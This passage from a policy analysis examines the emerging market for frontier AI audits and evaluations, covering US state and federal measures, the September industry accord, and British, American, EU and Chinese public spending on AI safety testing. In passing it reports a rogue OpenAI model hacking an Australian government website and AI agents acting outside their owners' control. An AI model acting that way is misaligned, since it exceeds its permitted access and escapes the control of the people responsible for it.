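In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI to delay the public release of its GPT-5.6 model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to staff that the government would approve access one customer at a time during a preview period, with a general release a couple of weeks later if all went well. Officials had already blocked Anthropic's Fable that month because they feared cyberattacks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* called this a de facto licensing regime and noted that officials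 had no defined standard for when a model was safe to release.

These events fit poorly with Trump's executive order of 2 June, which disclaims any power to require licences. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, described the order as voluntary in form but pointed to the mechanisms supporting it, including a review period before release and classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency. A developer can decline to take part, but after the GPT-5.6 episode it has reason to doubt that it could then release its model on schedule.

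A developer loses sales when a launch is delayed, so the arrangement gives it a strong incentive to show officials that a model is secure. Private evaluators may benefit only a little. They cannot run a classified test with a client beforehand, and neither the companies nor the government has to publish results or say who took part, according to CBS News. Most of the new work probably goes to government testers and the developers' own security teams. Altman said in September that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review, and he called the process productive.

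### State laws

California, New York and Illinois require some AI developers by law to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. In all three states, the main requirements apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives companies 15 days to report an incident, while New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act gives them 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must register with the state by then and will have to submit regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. National Law Review's *New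 York RAISE Act* adds that the state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit in November.

Neither New York nor California requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An early account of the New York law, Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, had listed an annual independent audit among its requirements, which would have guaranteed auditors a yearly contract with every large developer. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York has instead launched a research centre at Binghamton University, which will evaluate advanced AI systems and help officials review companies' safety plans. Some of the work that private auditors might have sold will therefore go to a public institution.

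Illinois is the first US state to create a market for frontier AI auditors by law. Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it has complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Its report must explain each failure to comply and recommend improvements, and the developer must publish a redacted version within 30 days of receiving it.

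Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary of these rules from the law firm Skadden, suggests that developers consider a trial audit before 2028. If they do, the law will create demand for audits before its deadline. There will still be few customers, because few companies have both the revenue and the computing power to qualify. The fines are also low for companies of this size. The $1 million fine for a first violation is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any large developer that the law covers.

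An Illinois audit checks whether a developer followed its own safety plan and met the law's other requirements, which is different from testing a model. The developer writes the plan, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, so a company with weak thresholds could pass.

### The Frontier Act

The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would require audits nationally and go beyond checks on paperwork. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office (2026) describes three groups of developers, each with more duties than the one before.

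| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety plan, register, and undergo an annual independent compliance audit |
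| Very large frontier | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years | Retain a licensed verification organisation for continuous assessment |

The verification organisations would have far more authority than today's evaluators. The Commerce Department would license them, and they could see a developer's unredacted records at any time. They would judge whether the developer's safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. If they found an imminent danger, they would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model. Congress's auditors would report every year on the market for verification and on whether the organisations were still independent of the AI industry.

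The bill has not advanced since it was introduced and referred to two House committees on the same day, according to the official history in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte said in September he hoped for a hearing in November. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

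State powers are the main obstacle. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers, and it is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reported that several safety specialists had spotted a flaw in the bill, which would override state laws before the federal system was ready, so Illinois could have lost its audit requirement before there was a replacement.

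On 19 November Trahan outlined a new version that would let stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It would also add audits for companies whose AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not signed on, and Trahan may go ahead without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, which improves the chances of a stricter bill in the House, but Trump could still veto it.

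### The September accord

For now, the nearest thing the United States has to a national audit requirement is the accord that Trump signed with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia on 29 September 2026. It calls for four layers of control. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and an internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and a committee of independent directors oversees everyone involved.

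In *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) quote Trump telling reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other". The accord's text is more modest. Mascellino reports that it commits the companies to meet regularly and agree on best practices, and allows that Congress might later put the measures into law.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Each agreed to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the board committees will aim to meet by the same date. The companies will therefore hire auditors up to a month before the standards those auditors are supposed to check are due. As Stan (2026) points out in *White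 House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, there is no deadline for finishing an audit.

The six companies with a deadline are a small group of customers, but they are among the richest companies in the world. It is unclear how much of their spending is new. For example, in mid-September, two weeks before the accord, Anthropic announced a partnership that gives evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture access similar to that of Anthropic employees. NPR links the growing use of outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI to a series of incidents in which AI systems behaved unexpectedly. Those incidents probably also helped to bring about the accord.

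The American measures stood as follows in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Outside examination |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No audit required |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | No audit required |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from 1 January 2027, with audits from 1 January 2028 | Annual compliance audit |
| Frontier Act | In committee, with a rewrite under way | Annual audit, plus a licensed verifier for the largest developers |
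| Executive order of 2 June | In effect, with an unpublished testing framework | Voluntary government testing |
| Accord of 29 September | Signed, with auditors due by 31 December 2026 | Voluntary audit, with no completion date |

### Dependable customers or expensive paperwork

Supporters of mandatory rules argue that without a legal requirement, evaluators have to accept whatever terms a developer offers. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine Astra before its release but received four. A standard that several evaluators have adopted says at least 20 are often necessary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

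A legal duty gives evaluators customers who have to buy their services, but legislators can change the law. The Omnibus moved the EU's deadline in the week before it was due to take effect. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, then replaced it in May 2026 with one based on notifying the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A vendor that hired staff to meet demand from Colorado's original law would have been better off with a few loyal customers. Trump has also ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

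Critics of mandatory audits say the audits will produce documents without making anyone safer. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, said in December that lawmakers must first decide what an AI audit measures and against which standards. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he suggested borrowing from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Schruers represents companies that would have to pay for the audits, but the objection is sound. It applies to the accord, whose signatories have yet to set their minimum standards, and to the many EU providers that will assess their own compliance.

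The best response is to change what the auditor examines. The Frontier Act's verifiers would judge whether safeguards work, so a developer could not satisfy them simply by following its own plan. That would require reliable tests, but evaluators told NPR that test results often fail to predict how a system will behave outside the test. The question of who pays the auditors would also remain. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, said his colleagues are looking for ways to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Accenture already has such a conflict because it also helps Anthropic sell AI tools to businesses.

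Rules may also favour large companies. The same legal advice costs a small provider a larger share of its revenue, and some small providers may leave a market instead of paying. CCIA has estimated that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from the faster adoption of AI that the group assumed would follow. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is of little use for judging the cost of auditing a handful of frontier developers.

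A more serious version of this complaint is regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves and keep out competitors. The journalist Rebecca Kern reports in Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws before they passed. OpenAI's Chris Lehane has called the strategy "reverse federalism", meaning that matching state laws could set a national standard before Congress acts. In July 2026, after Dean Ball of OpenAI predicted that the Trump administration would create legal risks for users of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, David Sacks accused the leading closed laboratories of regulatory capture, saying they wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Ball replied that the views were his own, not OpenAI's. He argued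 that, without a major breakthrough in technical safety, the most powerful open models were close to being too dangerous for national security.

The charge fits restrictions on open models better than it fits the audit laws. A ban on a free competitor would bring OpenAI customers, whereas the Illinois law imposes costs on OpenAI and exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. The AI Act has no such exemption for high-risk systems, although it allows small businesses to use simpler documentation, so its costs are more likely to fall on them.

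Established developers could still gain from the American laws. Anthropic and OpenAI already have safety teams, published plans and evaluators who know their systems, while a fast-growing rival would need all of these soon after crossing the revenue threshold. The auditing market could also favour large firms. A consultancy the size of Accenture can afford to wait until 2028 for Illinois's first compulsory audits, but a small evaluator needs other customers until then.

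## What governments spend on AI safety themselves

Governments also pay for AI safety directly, mainly by employing people who test models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has about £60 million a year for this. Its American counterpart, CAISI (now CAISSI), gets up to $10 million a year from Congress. Spending by the European Union and China is harder to compare because the people who do this work there belong to larger organisations.

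A sum in a government document may be a proposal, a legislature's permission to spend or a record of money committed. In the table below, "obligated" means an agency has legally bound itself to pay.

| Body and period | Stage | Sum for one year | Total for several years |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AISI, 2025/26 | Planned | £66m | – |
| UK: AISI, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Planned | £60m | £240m |
| UK: addition for AISI, October 2026 | Announced in the Budget | Not stated | £120m |
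| US: CAISI, fiscal 2026 | Appropriated | Up to $10m | – |
| US: CAISI, fiscal 2027 | Requested by the president | $27m | – |
| US: CAISI, fiscal 2027 | Proposed by a House committee | Up to $15m | – |
| US: all AI work at CAISI's parent agency, fiscal 2025 | Appropriated | $51.0m | – |
| US: all AI work at CAISI's parent agency, fiscal 2025 | Obligated | $38.2m | – |
| EU: AI Office safety contracts, 2025 | Offered for tender | – | About €9m |
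| China | No separate budget line | – | – |

Of these figures, only the $38.2 million is an amount that an agency obligated. It comes from NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* and covers all the agency's AI research, so most of it did not pay for tests of frontier models. NIST obligated about three-quarters of what Congress had appropriated. Hiring may be part of the reason, since NIST had 81 posts for AI work that year but the equivalent of only 67 full-time staff. It expected to obligate $70.0 million in fiscal 2026, $14 million more than that year's appropriation, presumably by using leftover funds.

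### Britain's institute

AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), not an independent agency. In October 2025 the department published plans to cut the institute's budget from £66 million to £60 million and hold it there for four years (DSIT, 2025). Inflation would reduce the budget's value further. DSIT said the money was meant to maintain current operations, and warned that all its figures were a guide and might not match actual spending. Over the same period it planned to more than double the budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious science, from £184 million to £400 million a year.

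The four-year total of £240 million is the same money as in an earlier announcement, so adding the two figures would count it twice. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported in 2025 that AISI would get £240 million out of £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan.

The Budget of 28 October 2026 changed this plan. In *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), HM Treasury promised the institute an additional £120 million (about $161 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). The Treasury did not say which years the money covers, although it specified three years for a smaller award to the AI Economics Institute. If the £120 million is spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, AISI's annual budget will rise by two-thirds, to £100 million. If it is spread over two years,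 the budget will double to £120 million. It is therefore hard to tell from the total how many more people AISI can employ at once.

The increase followed several alarming events. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that a rogue OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government health statistics website, and that on 22 October governments and companies shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. A year earlier, when the institute was already operating and its purpose was settled, ministers had planned no increase. The incidents probably did more than existing government policy to persuade the Treasury to spend more, though officials had presumably begun work on the Budget before the October shutdowns.

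AISI says on its website for *The Alignment Project* that it has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. That number excludes administrators and policy staff, and may include people who have since left. AISI describes itself as a unit that can operate like a start-up inside government.

### What the Budget headline includes

The Prime Minister's Office put the Budget's total for AI security at £500 million. Only about a quarter of that is for AISI, so the total for AI safety depends on which of the other measures count.

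| Measures counted | Running total |
|---|---|
| AISI | £120m |
| Plus the National Agentic Security Unit (£40m) | £160m |
| Plus the National AI Biosecurity Initiative (£165m) | £325m |
| Plus the National Cyber Shield (£60m) and a centre for finding software vulnerabilities (£70m) | £455m |
| The government's whole AI package | More than £700m |

The National Agentic Security Unit is to investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents act outside their owners' control, according to Professional Security (2026). Like AISI, it belongs in a narrow count because it deals with loss of control.

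The biosecurity and cyber money is more mixed, and much of it would make sense even without any concern about AI safety. The biosecurity money includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect and monitor biological threats, and £65 million for pathogen surveillance and medical countermeasures. Better surveillance would help as much in a natural outbreak as in one caused by a virus that someone designed with a chatbot. The Cyber Shield will use AI agents to defend networks against all kinds of attackers, whether or not they use AI, and £25 million of its budget is a challenge fund for British suppliers.

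Estimates of the Budget's spending on AI security differ. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by techUK, the trade association for British technology firms, counts more than £415 million, excluding the agentic unit. Professional Security reports £154 million for cyber defences. If that sum includes the Cyber Shield and the vulnerability centre, AI security comes to £479 million, close to the Prime Minister's figure, but if they are separate, the total is £609 million.

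The rest of the £700 million package is mostly for helping British AI companies grow and getting more organisations to use AI. Some of it could still reach safety firms, because an expanded procurement scheme will pay for research on AI security, assurance and safe adoption, as well as on health care. But techUK, which is helping the government carry out its assurance roadmap, notes that the roadmap has no dedicated funding.

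### CAISI's flat budget and falling influence

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That figure is a maximum, because the statement accompanying the 2026 spending law set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI work and "up to" $10 million of it for CAISI, Federal Budget IQ reported.

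Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's funding for the year higher, at about $15 million, because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal technology. It calculates from this that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, whereas the Associated Press story carried by ABC News puts the ratio at eight. The two ratios are compatible, since AISI's planned £60 million a year (about $80 million) is eight times the appropriation alone, and its £66 million for 2025/26 is about six times $15 million.

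One-off money has supported the American centre before. In July 2024 the General Services Administration, which manages federal property and purchasing, announced $10 million from the same fund to help the institute grow (GSA, 2024). Representative Haley Stevens, a Democrat, told FedScoop at the time that AI safety needed consistent appropriations instead. She and Jay Obernolte had asked Congress for another $10 million but had not got it.

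For fiscal 2027 the Trump administration requested far more. NIST proposed $27 million for CAISI, made up of an existing base of $11 million and an increase of $16 million. The increase would add 34 posts and pay for two kinds of work:

- rapid tests of American and foreign models for capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security ($11 million)
- research and published evaluations of frontier models, with a stated aim of promoting AI that protects free speech and American values ($5 million)

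Most of the new scientists would earn about $144,000 or $169,000 a year. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House science committee in July that experts in testing could easily earn more at private companies. AI was the only NIST programme for which the administration sought an increase. The same document proposed cutting NIST's total budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million, so CAISI would have grown within a much smaller agency.

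Congress has not agreed to the request. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) proposed up to $15 million, part of which would fund grants on AI chip security and location verification rather than testing models. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) bill was still a draft on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. A separate bill sponsored by Obernolte would establish CAISI in law and authorise $20 million a year, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

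Obernolte thinks CAISI needs about $100 million. He proposed that sum during the committee's work on his bill, then withdrew the proposal. He said nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need, while Transformer's sources blamed a House rule that capped new funding at $20 million.

A larger budget has broad support. In April, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations asked the House to increase funding for NIST and CAISI (ARI, 2026). The signatories included the safety organisation FAR.AI, Carnegie Mellon University and the software company Workday. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has also asked for more money and support for the centre. Support from a developer doesn't necessarily mean that it wants tougher scrutiny, because a well-staffed federal tester could spare developers delays or give Congress a reason to override state laws.

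The centre lost two leaders in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer reports that hostility to Anthropic was part of the reason. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

In May the Commerce Department removed details of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation. CAISI's publications stopped in June, and by August members of Congress were asking why. More recently, officials asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others think closer contact with the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps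 more money.

CAISI's appropriation was $10 million both before and after the centre lost its director twice and stopped publishing its findings. The steady funding shows that the government is committed to keeping the centre open, but the appropriations alone don't reveal either change.

NIST's own measure of success would be only a slightly better guide. NIST promised eight published reports on frontier models in 2027 if CAISI got the increase and four if it did not. With publication suspended, the centre would score zero however many models it tested. The measure also doesn't track whether anyone acted on the reports. According to Transformer's account of the decisions to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, CAISI appears to have tested the model days before officials took it offline, but its results had little influence on what they did.

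CAISI still has highly regarded staff, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. Transformer argues that CAISI needs legal authority as well as money, since nobody in the government or at the companies has to listen to it. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation, one of whose policy directors is involved in discussions of how Congress regulates AI, which is a reason to treat Transformer's recommendations with some care. However, the Associated Press independently confirms the turnover at CAISI and the halt to publication there.

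### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Office oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It is part of the European Commission, which pays the office's staff from a larger departmental budget, so its running costs are hard to isolate. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff. These included lawyers, economists and policy specialists, so the number who could test a model was much smaller.

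That year the Commission also invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, covering risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. This is small next to AISI's budget, but all of it was for outside contractors, so it could be worth more to a third-party evaluator than a much larger sum spent on civil servants. Both figures are more than a year old, and the office may have grown since.

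China's public spending on AI safety is difficult to measure because CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the regulators and the universities all do safety work alongside other work, and CnAISDA had no budget of its own in 2025.

To produce a figure comparable to AISI's, someone would have to go through these institutions and decide how much of their spending on salaries and computers was for safety. At Shanghai AI Laboratory, for instance, the same researcher might test a model for dangerous capabilities and also help to improve it. The lack of a budget line doesn't show whether China spends little or a great deal on safety.

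### How grants reach outside researchers

AISI's Alignment Project pays for research elsewhere on how to make advanced AI systems act as people intend. This directly enlarges the rest of the industry, which public spending on government testers does not. The first round, announced in February 2026, awarded more than £27 million to about 60 projects in eight countries, an average of about £450,000 each.

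The project offers grants of between £50,000 and £1 million, along with cloud computing and credits for using commercial models. Money alone might not be enough for a university team that wants to test, for example, whether a new training method makes a model less likely to deceive its users, because experiments on capable models need more computing power than most academics have. AISI's researchers can also help design the work and discuss it as it proceeds. If an idea has commercial potential, the project's private backers may also invest in it.

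The British government leads the project but does not pay for all of it. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Microsoft also gave support, but the announcement does not include a figure for it. Other backers include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the charity Schmidt Sciences and the Canadian and Australian safety institutes. Two more, UK Research and Innovation and ARIA, are British public bodies with their own budgets. Adding the whole £27 million to AISI's budget in a tally of British spending would therefore include foreign and private money, and could count some public money twice.

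Sixty projects is a large number for such a small field, and some may not have gone ahead without the grants. The list of awards does not show whether the research will be useful. In February the government said a second round would open in the summer of 2026, but the project's website later said AISI was unlikely to run a similar programme that year. A researcher who hired an assistant on a one-off grant would need another funder when it ended, although AISI does expect to offer other academic grants.

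The United States has used grants in this way on a smaller scale. Under the Biden administration, NIST gave Carnegie Mellon University $6 million to set up a centre for testing AI. About $3.8 million of the proposed increase for CAISI in fiscal 2027, or nearly a quarter, would go to research contracts and grants.

### Company money and public testers

OpenAI helps pay for a fund that AISI runs, and AISI tests OpenAI's models. An institute that hopes for another donation has a reason to avoid embarrassing the donor, even if nobody mentions it. The project's advisory board is not fully independent of the developers either, since one member works at Google DeepMind.

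Several facts make this less worrying. OpenAI's contribution is for outside researchers, not the teams that test its models, and it equals less than a tenth of AISI's budget for one year. Taxpayers would still fund AISI's testing if every company left the project. AISI has also continued to find faults in its donors' products. Transformer reports that documents published with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI discovered, and none from CAISI. This is good evidence that AISI reports problems to developers, but weaker evidence that it would publicly oppose a release, because the developers wrote those documents and chose what to put in them.

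AISI addresses the concern mostly through the project's design. The project has many funders, so no company is indispensable, and its advisory board also includes the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, argued for the arrangement, saying that independent teams need to test different assumptions and approaches. However, the February announcement set out no rule to keep donors out of grant decisions. Such a rule would be easy to publish and would address the concern more directly than having many partners.

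The new biosecurity laboratory depends more on developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised it up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice the public money for the laboratory. TVN24's Polish news report *Pierwsza taka instytucja na świecie. Wielka Brytania przeznaczy miliony* noted in October that nobody had announced the terms. It matters whether the companies can withdraw the credits and whether scientists may publish unflattering results about the models they use.

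Credits are also worth less than cash. The laboratory can't use them to pay a biologist or buy a sequencing machine, and scientists who build their methods around one company's models may find it expensive to switch to another's. The £200 million probably reflects what the companies charge for their models, not what it costs to run them. It should not be added to public spending.

The laboratory is separate from AISI, so these credits give developers no direct leverage over the institute's testers. Developers have more effective leverage because AISI has no regulatory powers and relies on them for early access to models. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their latest models from British testers until American laboratories had tested them. Although Britain had the larger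 testing budget, it could do little except negotiate.

The negotiations seem to have worked. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said on 12 October that AISI had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The extra £120 million announced later that month will pay for more testers and computers but does not oblige developers to give AISI their models.

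## How large the market is: company counts and sales forecasts

Public budgets leave out the companies that sell AI safety services to other businesses, and official statistics cover them poorly. Britain's system for classifying companies has no code for AI, let alone AI safety, according to the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study methodological annex*. Researchers therefore have to decide which companies to count and how much of each company's work to include. Because they make these choices differently, two estimates of the Chinese market in 2024 are about 200 times apart.

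### Britain's 524 companies

The British government's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (DSIT, 2024) reports 524 companies and £1.01 billion of gross value added (GVA). The consultancy Frontier Economics, which analysed the market for the paper, divided the companies into four groups and estimated that they employed 12,572 people.

| Group | Firms |
|---|---|
| Companies that develop AI | 225 |
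| Diversified firms, which also sell other services | 182 |
| Specialised AI assurance companies | 84 |
| In-house adopters, which use AI and check it themselves | 33 |

The developers and the specialists employ 96% of the workforce. The other 215 firms, two-fifths of the headline count, employ about 500 people, or little more than two each. The specialists produce £360 million of the GVA, an average of £4.3 million each. This is a lot for a group that DSIT describes as mostly very small to medium-sized businesses, so a few larger companies probably account for much of it.

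The study covers only commercial services. It excludes charities, universities and research institutes, even though they do much of the work on severe risks from frontier AI.

DSIT's main report leaves Frontier's method to a separate annex, but DSIT's later *AI and software cyber security market analysis* (2025) notes that the count of 84 specialists relied on broad terms such as "AI assurance", "AI governance" and "responsible AI". Frontier had previously searched for companies by their own descriptions. For the Open Data Institute's *Data assurance market*, researchers used software to read the websites of more than two million British businesses, and added news, social media and company records. That search found 890 firms with 30,000 staff, according to an independent report published by the UK government. If Frontier used a similar search in 2024, it could have counted a consultancy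 with no customers because its website had a page on responsible AI.

Companies that develop AI are harder to measure because Frontier had to separate their assurance work from everything else they do. If a developer has 200 employees and ten of them test its models, only those ten belong in the count. The main report does not give the shares that Frontier used, although they greatly affect the total. Non-specialist firms account for £650 million of the £1.01 billion. If Frontier credited them with twice as much assurance work as they do, the correct total would be about £690 million.

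A comparison with the whole AI sector suggests that Frontier defined assurance broadly. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* reports 3,713 firms, 64,539 jobs and £5.8 billion of GVA in 2023. On Frontier's figures, assurance would equal 17% of that GVA and nearly 20% of the jobs. Some assurance workers are probably at consultancies that the study left out, but shares this large are believable only if assurance includes a good deal of ordinary testing, documentation and risk management.

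Measuring GVA instead of revenue avoids one kind of double counting. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) describes how the police outsourced tests of live facial recognition to the National Physical Laboratory, which subcontracted a private company. Adding up revenue would count the subcontractor's fee twice, once at the laboratory and once at the company. GVA counts it once because it subtracts what each organisation buys from others.

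*Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025), from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, gives the £1 billion as revenue, but the figure is gross value added (GVA). The AI sector as a whole had revenue of £14.2 billion in 2023, almost two and a half times its GVA. If the same ratio held for assurance, the 524 firms' sales would be about £2.5 billion.

### From 17 specialists to 84

DSIT's main evidence of growth is that the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study*, published in 2023, found only 17 specialised AI assurance companies, compared with Frontier's 84. But the earlier study, carried out by other contractors, set out to map the entire AI sector, while Frontier looked specifically for assurance firms and could be expected to find more. A rise from 17 to 84 in two years would also be extraordinary, since the number of firms in the whole British AI sector grew by only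 17% between 2022 and 2023. Some of the increase is probably real, because interest in AI soared after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but the two counts do not measure how much.

DSIT got much smaller numbers when it asked a narrower question. For DSIT's 2025 cyber security study, the research firm Perspective Economics looked for companies that protect AI systems from attack. It listed 2,537 companies from existing databases and web searches, shortlisted 303 that might do this work, and found readable websites for 268 of them. A language model and human reviewers then looked for clear evidence of relevant products, such as protection for training data, and excluded companies that only use AI to improve ordinary cyber security.

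This left 66 firms, including 14 small specialists that do no other work and have a median of 16 staff in Britain. DSIT calls the data "informative only" because the classification involved subjective judgement. But the 2025 study sets out its steps and exclusions, so another researcher could repeat it and challenge the result.

### Is Britain ahead of other countries?

DSIT reports that Britain's AI assurance market is larger relative to GDP than those of the United States, Germany and France. A footnote in the PDF edition says the comparison uses 2023 GDP. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, so an American market seven times as large as the British one would still be smaller by this measure. The main report does not give the other countries' totals.

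Such a comparison could favour Britain for several reasons. "AI assurance" is the British government's term, and DSIT acknowledges that the US standards agency, NIST, prefers "AI risk management". A search for British terms would miss American companies that do the same work under another name, and a search in English would miss some German and French ones. Foreign companies with British offices can also raise the British total. In the cyber security study, 38% of the 66 firms had their headquarters in the United States.

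The ranking may still be right, since Britain has a large financial sector and DSIT names financial services among the specialists' main customers. But a ranking like this requires the same search in all four countries, using each country's own language and terms.

DSIT has not updated the figures. Its web page for the study shows no changes since 6 November 2024, and techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* still used the same estimates in June 2026. Karner and colleagues date Frontier's analysis to May 2024, so much of the data probably describes 2023 or earlier. The market may have changed a lot since then. The British AI sector's GVA doubled to £11.8 billion in 2024, and DSIT expects demand for assurance to rise with the use of AI. If assurance had grown as fast as the rest of the sector, it would have been worth about £2 billion before the government published its roadmap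 in 2025.

### Two projections for 2035

Frontier projected that the market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035. The UK government's roadmap, published ten months after DSIT's study, raised this to more than £18.8 billion. Both figures are GVA, so they are comparable with the £1.01 billion for 2024. The annual growth rate that each one implies over 11 years is

(value in 2035 ÷ value in 2024)^(1/11) − 1

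which comes to about 18% for the lower projection and 30% for the higher one. Growth compounds, so the extra 12 percentage points a year make the market almost three times as large by 2035.

According to Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market*, the lower projection assumes that growth continues at the rate of the previous five years, even if many of the current barriers in the assurance market persist. The higher projection assumes that Britain removes barriers to the widespread use of AI, so it depends mostly on how many hospitals, banks and factories adopt AI, and only indirectly on how well the government supports assurance firms. The roadmap gives the £18.8 billion figure in its ministerial foreword and shows no calculation.

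The lower figure, £6.53 billion, is roughly what Frontier expected if past trends continued. The UK government's press release, *Ensuring trust in AI to unlock £6.5 billion over next decade*, presented the figure as though it depended on official action, describing a market "poised to grow six-fold" and announcing new support for businesses. The benefit of government support would be any growth beyond past trends, and nobody has published an estimate of it.

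It is also optimistic to assume that such a young industry will keep up its past growth for 11 years. Companies can grow quickly when they start from almost nothing, but the same percentage growth becomes harder to sustain as they get bigger. Before allowing for inflation, the higher projection would make AI assurance alone almost five times as large as the whole British cyber security industry was in 2019, when that industry employed 43,000 people and contributed nearly £4 billion.

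### Why companies may buy too little assurance

Frontier estimated that customers could be spending between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion more on assurance than suppliers were earning. The top of that range is almost five times the bottom, so the estimate is a weak guide to how much demand is missing. More usefully, Frontier explains the gap by identifying four market failures, which are reasons why buyers and sellers acting in their own interest may produce less of something than society would benefit from.

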